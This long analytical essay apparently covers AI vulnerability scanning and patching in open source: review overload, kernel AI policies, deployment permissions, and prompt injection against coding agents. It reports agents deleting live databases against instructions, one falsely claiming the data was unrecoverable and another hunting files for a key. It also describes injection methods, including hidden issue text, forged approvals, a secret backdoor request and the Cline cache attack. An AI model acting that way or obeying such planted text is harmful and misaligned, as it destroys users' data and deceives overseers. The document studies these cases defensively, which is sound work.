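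Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic said in October it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. In November, after Anthropic stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the dashboard showed 3,225. If most of the difference was duplicates, maintainers received well over a thousand duplicate reports.

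Garrity also doubts Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2 percent, which is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real. The rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so a true positive can still be of no use to the project.

curl's experience fits this. Stenberg received 45 reports from Anthropic. By VulnCheck's count of the 34 that had been published, curl's maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to assess nine. Something similar had happened in May, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. Mythos had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the team accepted one. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already describes, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

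Other projects may get better results, because few have had as much testing as curl. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports a trial in which penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report, found 11 genuine but already known, and rejected one. However, a tester mainly has to establish that a flaw is real, while a maintainer also has to decide whether it matters given how people use the software.

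The trial was for OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic launched in October 2026. It sends findings to maintainers without human review, but only to projects that ask for them, and maintainers can pause the reports. Anthropic is short of reviewers, and this shifts the review work to the maintainers. Anthropic says the service is meant for teams that can already keep up with verified reports, which rules out the projects with the worst backlogs.

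Some maintainers have taken breaks from security work. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its own from September 17 to October 6, following a summer break at curl. No emergency came up during the OpenJS pause. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript. The foundation had published 146 CVE records in 2026 by late October, compared with three in all of 2025.

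### Review under load

Paid reviewers at companies can run short of time too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer, which the company met in ten months.

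By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent. Since the total had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share that received automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave twice as many approvals without comment as before. A reviewer who approves without comment may have studied the change closely and found nothing wrong. But it's hard to see why the extra changes would have needed so much less discussion, especially since the median pull request had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

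He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is decent evidence that quality didn't fall sharply, but a new vulnerability can go unnoticed for years. The study covers only one company, which had set a target that became harder to meet whenever a reviewer refused a change.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests across GitHub receive no review. AI agents write most of the reviews that do happen, and the people involved are often instructing the agent rather than judging its work. A project that counts reviews could easily overestimate how much people have checked.

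When a reviewer rarely objects, it is hard to know why. AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and patches vulnerabilities, reviews its fixes for well-known projects by hand before sending them. AISLE writes in *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* that this review "only rarely changes anything". The patches may need little correction, and OpenSSL accepted five of them into one release after its own review. But reviewers who had stopped reading closely would also rarely change anything. AISLE could test this by including some patches it knows are wrong and counting how many its reviewers reject.

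Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how it could spread through a review process. In this hypothetical case, an agent writes a confident description of a change but links it to the wrong bug report, and the developer in charge accepts the description. Other agents then summarise the change on that basis and choose reviewers who know the wrong part of the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue as topics for controlled studies of AI-written pull requests, so nobody knows how strong the bias is among people who review security patches.

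*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of reviews written by a language model. The AI reviews changed what the developers paid attention to, and the developers found more minor problems. They did not find more serious ones, save time or feel more confident. An AI review that draws the libfolio maintainer's attention to a badly named variable could leave her less time for the size check.

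The effect may also grow over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' comments, suggests that large volumes of AI-written code make reviews shallower, and that shallow reviewing then erodes the skill reviewers need. The theory rests on opinions, but it is plausible because people build skill by doing the work themselves, as curl's team does when it writes its own patches.

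### Who signs for a Linux patch

A Linux kernel patch must carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the code.

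Before a person submits anything, the document also requires an AI assistant to try to reproduce the bug, write a fix, test it, and state plainly what it could not build or test. The assistant may never send a report or patch itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

The submitter signs the patch, so independent approval has to come from the maintainer who decides whether to accept it. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* allows maintainers to reject AI-generated work outright, ask for extra testing, or review it after human-written patches. These rules give maintainers unusual freedom to refuse patches and make someone answerable for each one. However, they don't give submitters or maintainers more time, and the signature doesn't show whether the submitter read the code.

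The policy came out of a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, who pushed for it, promised a written text without committing to enforce it. The requirement that patches written with AI carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model has already weakened. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and added little useful information. At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. The project adopted the shorter tag, but by early November the page no longer mentioned any tag, though the separate guidelines still include a request to identify which parts of a patch a tool affected.

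### Whether a shortage of reviewers justifies removing review

The numbers in the following example are invented. A project receives 1,000 patches, of which 5 percent, or 50, are flawed. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the flawed patches let 10 through. Hurried reviewers who catch 40 percent let 30 through. In general, if there are N patches, a share f of them are flawed, and reviewers catch a share c of those, the number that gets through is

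N × f × (1 − c)

With no review, c is zero and all 50 get through. (Against an author who deliberately disguises a flaw, as in the XZ Utils back door, c would probably be lower.)

A shortage of reviewers doesn't justify ending review on its own. In this example, hurried reviewers miss most flawed patches but still stop 20 of them. Dropping review could still be right if the delay it causes does enough harm, which is the wider argument for speed.

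The argument for letting agents merge their own patches also depends on which work is short of people. Most of Glasswing's candidate flaws have not been confirmed as real, and many confirmed flaws have no patch yet. Letting an agent merge its own patches would not reduce the backlog of more than 31,000 candidates that no outside firm has reviewed. The argument applies better to the company in He and colleagues' paper, where finished code was waiting for reviewers.

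Fewer reports would give maintainers more time to review each one. The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026, after a year in which only 5 percent of submissions were genuine, although the payments had brought in 81 real vulnerabilities since 2019. Ending them may discourage people who submit junk for money, but it doesn't reduce the number of real flaws that AI can find, and curl was still receiving more than one report a day in 2026. Smaller projects have fewer people to handle so many reports, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that their maintainers fear they will be flooded next.

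A company that runs a patching agent on its own code can control the flow of fixes more directly. When Help Net Security asked GitHub's Oliveira about an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight, he said customers can group fixes into campaigns and set the pace themselves. A slower pace leaves known flaws open for longer.

**Better evidence** makes each decision quicker. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that when a report comes with a working exploit, an engineer can verify it right away. To judge the patch as well, the engineer needs evidence such as tests by someone who didn't write it. If such evidence let the project in the invented example filter out half the flawed patches before review, the hurried reviewers would let 15 through instead of 30. That assumes they still catch 40 percent, which is optimistic because the remaining flawed patches would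 be harder to spot.

Paying reviewers would address the shortage most directly, but much of the new money is for other work. In August 2026 Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to TNW (2026). The grants will support patching, automated scanning and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Because credits pay for model use, they are likely to give maintainers more patches to review without funding any reviewers. Even funding for reviewers would take time to help, since new reviewers must first learn the code.

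**Sorting by risk** uses the existing reviewers where they matter most. Oliveira recommends fixing first the flaws attackers are already exploiting or can reach, and those in systems the business depends on. This order is sensible for deciding what to fix, but a flaw's urgency is different from the danger of a wrong patch. An urgent flaw may need only a one-line fix that is easy to check, while a patch for a trivial bug in the login code could let anyone in. Reviewers should spend their time on the second kind of patch, even if it can wait a week.

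Suppose the reviewers in the invented example have time to review 500 patches carefully and still catch 80 percent of the flawed ones among them. Suppose also that a good ranking puts 40 of the 50 flawed patches in those 500.

| Arrangement | Flawed patches merged | Patches left waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hurried review of all 1,000 | 30 | 0 |
| No review | 50 | 0 |
| Careful review of the riskiest 500, no review of the rest | 18 | 0 |
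| Careful review of the riskiest 500, the rest wait | 8 | 500 |
| Careful review of a random 500, no review of the rest | 30 | 0 |

With a good ranking, the project can skip half its reviews and still merge fewer flawed patches than if it hurried through all of them. If the ranking is no better than chance, the project merges 30 flawed patches, the same number as with hurried review. If an agent does the ranking, the project needs to check a random sample of the patches the agent ranks as safe.

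## Authority to change running systems

A flawed patch that gets past reviewers harms nobody until someone installs it. If the libfolio maintainers merge a wrong size check on Monday and notice on Tuesday, they can restore the old code before any hospital runs the new version. An agent with the right to deploy could install the same patch on a hospital's server right away, and the server would then use the wrong check on the next letter from a clinic.

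The effects of patching a running system can also be hard to undo. A repository keeps every earlier version of its files, but a running server holds data that no repository records, such as emails that arrived in the last hour. If a bad patch corrupts those emails, reinstalling the old version of the software won't repair them.

Deploying also takes credentials, the passwords and keys that a machine accepts as proof of who is asking. An account that can install software on a server can usually also read its data, stop its programs and create more accounts. An operator who hands over such an account so that an agent can install one patch has handed over the server. (If a company's pipeline installs every merged change automatically, a party that may only merge has much of this authority too.)

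### Four ways to protect a live server

**Installing a released update** replaces the old libfolio with the distribution's new package. The agent needs permission to request one named package, signed by the distribution, and to restart the records software. It doesn't need an administrator's login, because a small program that holds the login can carry out the request and reject all others, including requests for older versions.

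**Changing a setting** might mean making the records software reject scans from outside clinics until the fix arrives. The agent needs permission to change only that setting, and only to values on a short list. Write access to the whole configuration file is much broader, since these files often specify which programs run and who may log in.

**Blocking an attack pattern** means stopping malicious input before it reaches the flawed program. A filter between the hospital and the internet could drop any scan larger than its header states. The agent needs permission to add blocking rules for that one server, preferably rules that expire after a few days. It doesn't need access to the server itself. A bad rule can block genuine letters, but deleting it restores normal service. The flaw remains, and an attacker may find a scan that the rule doesn't match. Google Cloud is previewing a managed set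 of such rules, according to Help Net Security, and its agents that investigate attacks submit proposed countermeasures to a person for approval.

A hospital can fix a program without a restart by replacing the faulty function in memory while the program runs. Whoever can write to a program's memory controls the program and can reach every patient record it can open. If the program is the operating system's kernel, they control the whole machine. The agent should therefore never have this permission itself. It can instead submit the patch to a loader, a program that applies only patches the distribution has signed. The change disappears at the next restart unless someone also updates the copy on disk.

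### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In the August 2016 final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, seven cyber reasoning systems defended network services against one another and decided whether to install patches, all without human help. Each system received compiled programs it had never seen. It could attack its rivals' copies and replace its own with patched ones.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped design. In each of 96 rounds, a system's score for a service was

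availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the patched program failed tests or used much more memory or computing time than the original. The security score was 2, or 1 if any rival broke in during that round. The evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals the system broke into.

To imitate the effect of downtime, the organisers set availability to zero for one round whenever a system replaced a program. Rivals could inspect the replacement during that round.

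If a system never attacks anyone and its patches always work, it earns 2 points a round for each service that no rival breaks into. Patching a service in advance loses the 2 points for the round of the replacement. Waiting for a break-in loses 1 point in the round of the attack and 2 in the round of the replacement, but only if an attack succeeds. If the probability of a successful attack is p, waiting loses 3p points on average, which is less than 2 whenever p is below two-thirds. Rivals proved 20 of the 82 services vulnerable, or 24 percent. At that rate, waiting loses an average of about 0.7 points per service.

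Price and colleagues also conclude that patching only after an attack would have scored higher. Some teams said in interviews that the lost round had led them to delay patches and avoid replacing a program twice. One team's system generally waited for a break-in before patching, while another replaced all but three of its services whether or not anyone had attacked them. Most teams avoided network filters, partly because they couldn't predict how much a filter would slow a service down.

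The pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016) calculated from the published scores that a system that did nothing would have come third, ahead of five of the seven finalists. The winner, Mayhem, did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. The calculation may overstate how well the idle system would have done, since some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against the originals.

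Waiting to patch made sense in the game because a break-in lost a team only half of a round's points. A hospital can't get stolen records back by patching later. Anyone who lets an AI system decide when to patch has to choose how much weight to give downtime and break-ins, and if those weights are wrong, the system will consistently make bad decisions.

Some systems also removed or kept the wrong patches. One was supposed to restore the original program if a replacement performed badly, but it removed patches that were working perfectly because an unrelated service was using up the processor that all the services shared. Another left broken replacements in place because its developers had deleted the relevant code at the last minute. Several teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied and installed them, though no rival did.

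Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, called it "clear proof of principle that machine-speed, scalable cyber defense is indeed possible", according to DARPA (2016). The systems patched at machine speed, but judging by the scores, most gained little or nothing from it.

### The CrowdStrike update

A faulty deployment can cause widespread damage even when no AI agent is involved. CrowdStrike sells software that monitors customers' computers for attacks, and part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole machine. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

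CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash back to February:

1. CrowdStrike released a new version of the sensor with a template for detecting a certain kind of attack. The template listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few updates that used the template allowed any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for it.
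3. The July update contained the first rule that needed the 21st value. An automatic validator passed the rule because it, too, assumed that there were 21 inputs.
4. The sensor tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

Like libfolio, the sensor lacked a size check, but it read past the end of its data instead of writing past it. CrowdStrike added the check six days later.

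CrowdStrike handled the update less cautiously because it classed it as configuration data, not code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration updates had no such stages. CrowdStrike's permission was too broad because the company could update all its customers' machines at once with data that a kernel program would read. The company has since introduced stages for these updates and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

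Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't received it but did not repair the others. GeekWire reported that administrators had to start each computer in safe mode and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that they had to do this by hand unless they could automate it. By July 29, ten days later, about 99 percent of the sensors were online again.

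### AI agents on live systems

The agents in the following cases were doing general programming or office work, and none is known to have been patching a vulnerability. A patching agent with the same access could do the same damage, though the main commercial patching tools come without permission to deploy.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent's permissions stayed the same.

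Replit's agent had write access to live data during development, which was too broad. Replit used a single database for development and the live app, so the agent couldn't work on one without having access to the other. After the agent deleted the live data, it falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it, but he recovered it himself. Replit then split the database in two, and according to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database.

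The next case is disputed. In December 2025 part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour outage. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which also describes a second outage involving another Amazon tool. The tools reportedly had a human operator's permissions and could act without anyone else's approval.

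Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It says the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It calls the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". The Stack quotes the company as explaining that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

Amazon's explanation is compatible with the report that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon said that the engineer's role was too broad and that a person with that role could have made the same mistake. But an agent given an engineer's role can choose any action the role allows, including some the engineer would never have considered. Amazon now requires peer review for production access, so one engineer alone can no longer give an agent that access. A much larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours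 and disrupted Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for that outage.

In late April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task when its credentials didn't work. According to The Daily WTF, it decided to delete and recreate a storage volume, searched the company's files for a key, and used the one it found to send the deletion command to Railway, the hosting provider.

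The company's founder says he had created that key to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything. The key had far more authority than it needed. The agent could read a file and send a message over the network, and those two permissions were enough to let it delete all the company's data. The backups didn't help because they were on the same volume. Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reports that deletions requested this way used to take effect at once, with no way to undo them, and that Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to cover them. Google Cloud is previewing a way for agents to identify themselves to other services without long-lived keys, which would leave fewer keys stored in files.

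At least three more cases followed in 2026:

- In July, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report, blames unrestricted rights. An agent working on a test database needs no credentials for the live one.
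- In September, a developer told an agent to work only on copies of his files. The test folder contained 614 links back to the originals, and when the agent cleaned up the folder it followed them and deleted 48,218 working files, along with the repository's stored history. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* takes this from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. The agent's right to delete files extended beyond the test folder.
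- In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. If the report is right, the agent could delete the only usable copy of the finished work.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage. The count alone doesn't show how often agents fail, because that also depends on how many are in use.

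In all these cases, the agent did the damage by deleting something. Databases and cloud services can usually grant permission to delete data separately from permission to add or change it, and many maintenance tasks don't require deletion. Withholding delete permission protects only partly, since an agent that can change a record can also overwrite it with nonsense.

### Staged rollout and rollback

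A vendor can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing it on a few machines first and waiting to see whether they fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor has a million machines that run libfolio. It installs a patch on 1 percent of them, then extends it to 10 percent, then to all. If the patch contains an accidental fault, the vendor has a 70 percent chance of noticing it at each of the first two stages, and it stops as soon as it notices.

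| When the vendor notices | Probability | Machines affected | Probability × machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 1 percent | 0.7 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| At 10 percent | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 100,000 | 21,000 |
| After the full rollout | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |

A fault affects 118,000 machines on average, which is the sum of the last column, compared with a million without stages. About three-quarters of that average comes from the 9 percent of faults that the vendor misses twice.

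The calculation assumes that the second stage gives the vendor a fresh chance to notice a fault. If a fault appears only on a type of machine that the vendor doesn't monitor, the vendor will miss it in both stages for the same reason. In the worst case, the vendor never catches a fault in the second stage that it missed in the first, and the average rises to 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 307,000 machines.

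Releasing a security patch in stages leaves some machines vulnerable for longer. During the first stage, 990,000 machines still have the old flaw, and attackers can learn about it from the new version. A blocking rule can protect some of those machines until they receive the patch.

Once the vendor notices a fault, it also has to repair the machines that already have it. Rollback returns them to the previous version, but only if they still work well enough to receive it, and most of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed did not. Rolling back libfolio would also bring back the overflow, and it would not restore deleted records. To recover those records, the hospital needs backups that the deploying agent has no permission to delete.

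Staged rollout does not protect against a flaw that stays inactive until the last stage is over. Suppose the vendor finishes rolling out the patched libfolio in October, but a date-handling bug makes it reject every letter starting on January 1. The chance of noticing the fault at each stage is zero instead of 70 percent, so all million machines receive the patch and fail on the same day.

The flaw in CrowdStrike's sensor passed through the staged release process in February 2024 and caused no trouble for almost five months, until a later update triggered it. Sending that update out in stages would have limited the damage. But a date or a malicious letter can also trigger a flaw. A date arrives everywhere at once, and an attacker can send a letter at any time, so in those cases the vendor has no second rollout to stop. Longer stages would help only if the flaw became active before they ended.

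## Outsiders who steer a patching agent

An attacker who wants to get into the hospital's server can look for a flaw in libfolio. If an AI agent helps to maintain libfolio, the attacker can also write something the agent will read to try to make it add a flaw. This requires a GitHub account but no permission to change libfolio's code, because the agent already has that permission.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone induces it to use rights they lack themselves. The name dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there recorded statistics in a file in its home directory, so the operators let it write to any file in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's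 billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy doesn't blame the compiler code that wrote the debugging output, which was correct until the operators gave the compiler its extra right. He argues that the compiler "serves two masters": it had one right from the operators and others from the user, and it had no way to specify which right to use when it opened a file. He proposes that the user pass the compiler a token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The Unix shell does something similar when it opens files and hands them to a program.

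### Why a patching agent is easy to confuse

Maintainers give a patching agent its rights, but strangers write much of what it reads, including bug reports, pull requests, code comments, and the documentation of outside libraries. Suppose the report of libfolio's overflow also claims that files from one brand of scanner must skip the new size check. The agent has to read the report to find the flaw, and it may treat the claim as part of its instructions. This is called prompt injection, where text from an outsider gets into a language model's input and the model follows it as an instruction.

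David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes only the initial of his surname, compares prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent this by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the maintainers' instructions and the outsider's report as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the outsider's text or train the model to give it less weight, but David C doubts that this will ever fully solve the problem. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can do.

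He also passes on the rule that, while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent on a public project like libfolio can still do a lot. Any stranger can read the code, run it on their own machine and open a pull request, so an agent that does these things in response to a stranger's report gives the stranger no new rights. The stranger does gain rights if the agent can also merge pull requests or read the project's secrets.

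### A sorting agent and a release key

In December 2025 the makers of Cline, a coding agent, set up a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new issues in Cline's GitHub repository. According to *Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026), Claude could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. It could also run commands on the temporary machine that hosted the workflow, and any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue.

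That machine was less isolated than it seemed because the sorting workflow shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later runs, with the nightly workflow that released Cline. An outsider who steered the agent through an issue title could use it to tamper with the cache, even though the agent had read-only access to the code. The release workflow would then run the outsider's code with access to the publishing keys, which could let the outsider build and release Cline.

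The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, 2026. The company acted only after he published it on February 9, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its keys, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public library from which developers install JavaScript packages. On February 17 someone used the key that was still active to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which quotes the grith.ai blog, reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged, but someone could have used the same key to publish something much worse.

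Rizwan doesn't say how the intruder got the key. The grith.ai blog attributes the theft to instructions in an issue title. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* supports this with a timeline showing that an attacker's account opened and closed several test issues on January 31, before Khan had published anything.

Cline's makers removed AI sorting and decided that any future version would have read-only access and no ability to run commands. They also removed the cache from release workflows and stopped using long-lived npm keys. Rizwan concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

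### Coding assistants with altered releases

An attacker can also reach an agent by altering the agent's own software. In July 2025 an intruder did this to the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant for code editors. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an overly permissive GitHub token in the build configuration. The intruder used the token to add code to the extension's repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A person who claimed responsibility said they had submitted a pull request and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

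AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the added text contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the instructions from running. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released a clean version. Developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times by then, though many may never have received version 1.84.0.

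The intruder apparently got in without tricking any AI system, but meant the assistants on customers' machines to act for them. Those assistants would have received the intruder's instructions from their own software, where neither the customer nor the model would expect a stranger's text.

For about 11 hours in October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, carried a tampered version of the Claude Code extension. It affected up to 5,000 users, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). The extension collected details about each machine and tried to give the attacker remote access, but Cursor said a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines. Cursor removed the extension and rebuilt the marketplace.

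### How often strangers try this on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The true number is higher, because they did not count instructions written in visible text.

More than half of the attacks, 24, targeted an agent that the project itself ran, usually one that sorts issues. Nineteen tried to steal passwords or keys. Eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example with a fake note that someone had already reviewed the issue and that Microsoft's sorting agent must let it through. In nine cases the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, which they could have learned only by reading the project's workflow files.

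In one of the 43, which is close to what a patching agent does, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent implement requests from users. One user requested a new command and also asked the agent to make it award that user a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. An agent that treats each request as a specification will write the back door, so the requester doesn't need to break into anything.

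Nakibly and Babo also found ten projects whose own agents record approvals or skipped checks as markers in hidden comments. Anyone who can comment can type the same markers, so a stranger can effectively approve changes if the program that reads them doesn't check who wrote them. The researchers did not test whether these programs check authorship, and they saw no attack that copied a project's real markers.

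### Who chose the outcome

Suppose an agent changed libfolio's main code to let files from one brand of scanner skip the size check. The same code could result from an error, manipulation or goal divergence. In an error, the agent misunderstood the file format, and nobody chose the result. In manipulation, a stranger chose the result and wrote a report that persuaded the agent to add the exception. In goal divergence, the agent added the exception to serve an aim that its operators never gave it.

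A method used by Nakibly and Babo could help maintainers recognise manipulation. They gave AI models each attack twice, once with the hidden text and once without, and blamed the hidden text only if the model took the harmful action with it but not without it. The libfolio maintainers could rerun their agent without the suspicious part of the report and see whether it still wrote the exception. They would need several runs, since a model's output varies.

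An attacker can steer even a perfectly loyal agent, one that wants only what the maintainers want, without changing its goals, by giving it a false belief about what the maintainers decided. For example, the agent might read a convincing comment in which a maintainer appears to explain that the team has agreed to the exception because this scanner writes faulty headers. The agent would then add the exception because it is loyal.

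Evidence that an agent has good goals is not enough to justify letting it merge or deploy. Hardy's compiler had no goals at all, and the billing records were still lost. A loyal and careful agent would check before weakening a security measure, and this would stop many attacks. But to find out who wrote a comment, the agent needs a source of information that strangers can't write to, and it must know when to consult it.

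### How much better models help

Newer models resist such instructions more often. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark in which attackers get repeated attempts. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic reported that result for its own model in its own software.

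Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. Four models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5, never carried out the attacker's instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, did so in eight cases (19 percent). Operators are likely to choose a model like Luna for an agent that reads every new issue, because it costs less to run. Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases. This kept the attacker from steering it, but an attacker who only wants libfolio's overflow to stay unpatched might be satisfied with an agent that stops working on the report.

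Resistance also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. Files that agents expect to contain instructions seem especially risky. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the firm Forever Security found a planted file of this kind on a customer's computer. In the firm's tests, OpenAI's Codex installed the malicious package named in the file in more than 90 percent of attempts, and Claude Code obeyed a different file about half the time. The attack requires a user to open the agent in the folder with the planted file, so these rates don't apply to an agent that only reads bug reports.

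How much a small attack success rate matters depends on how many reports are hostile. Suppose a company's patching agents read 5,000 reports a day. The average number of successful attacks per day is the number of hostile reports multiplied by the chance that each one works. The table uses Opus 5's rate for a single attempt and Luna's rate in the replay. The two rates come from different sets of attacks, so they only illustrate a strong and a weak defence.

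| Hostile reports a day | If 0.2 percent succeed | If 19 percent succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0015 (one in 3.3 million) | One success in about 900 years | One in about 10 years |
| 5 | One in 100 days | About one a day |
| 50 | One in 10 days | 9 or 10 a day |

A strong model would almost remove the danger at the rate Nakibly and Babo measured, but attackers choose their targets, and 19 of the 43 attacks targeted the repositories of six large technology companies. An agent that could merge changes into a library on millions of machines would be worth many more attempts than one that can only label issues.

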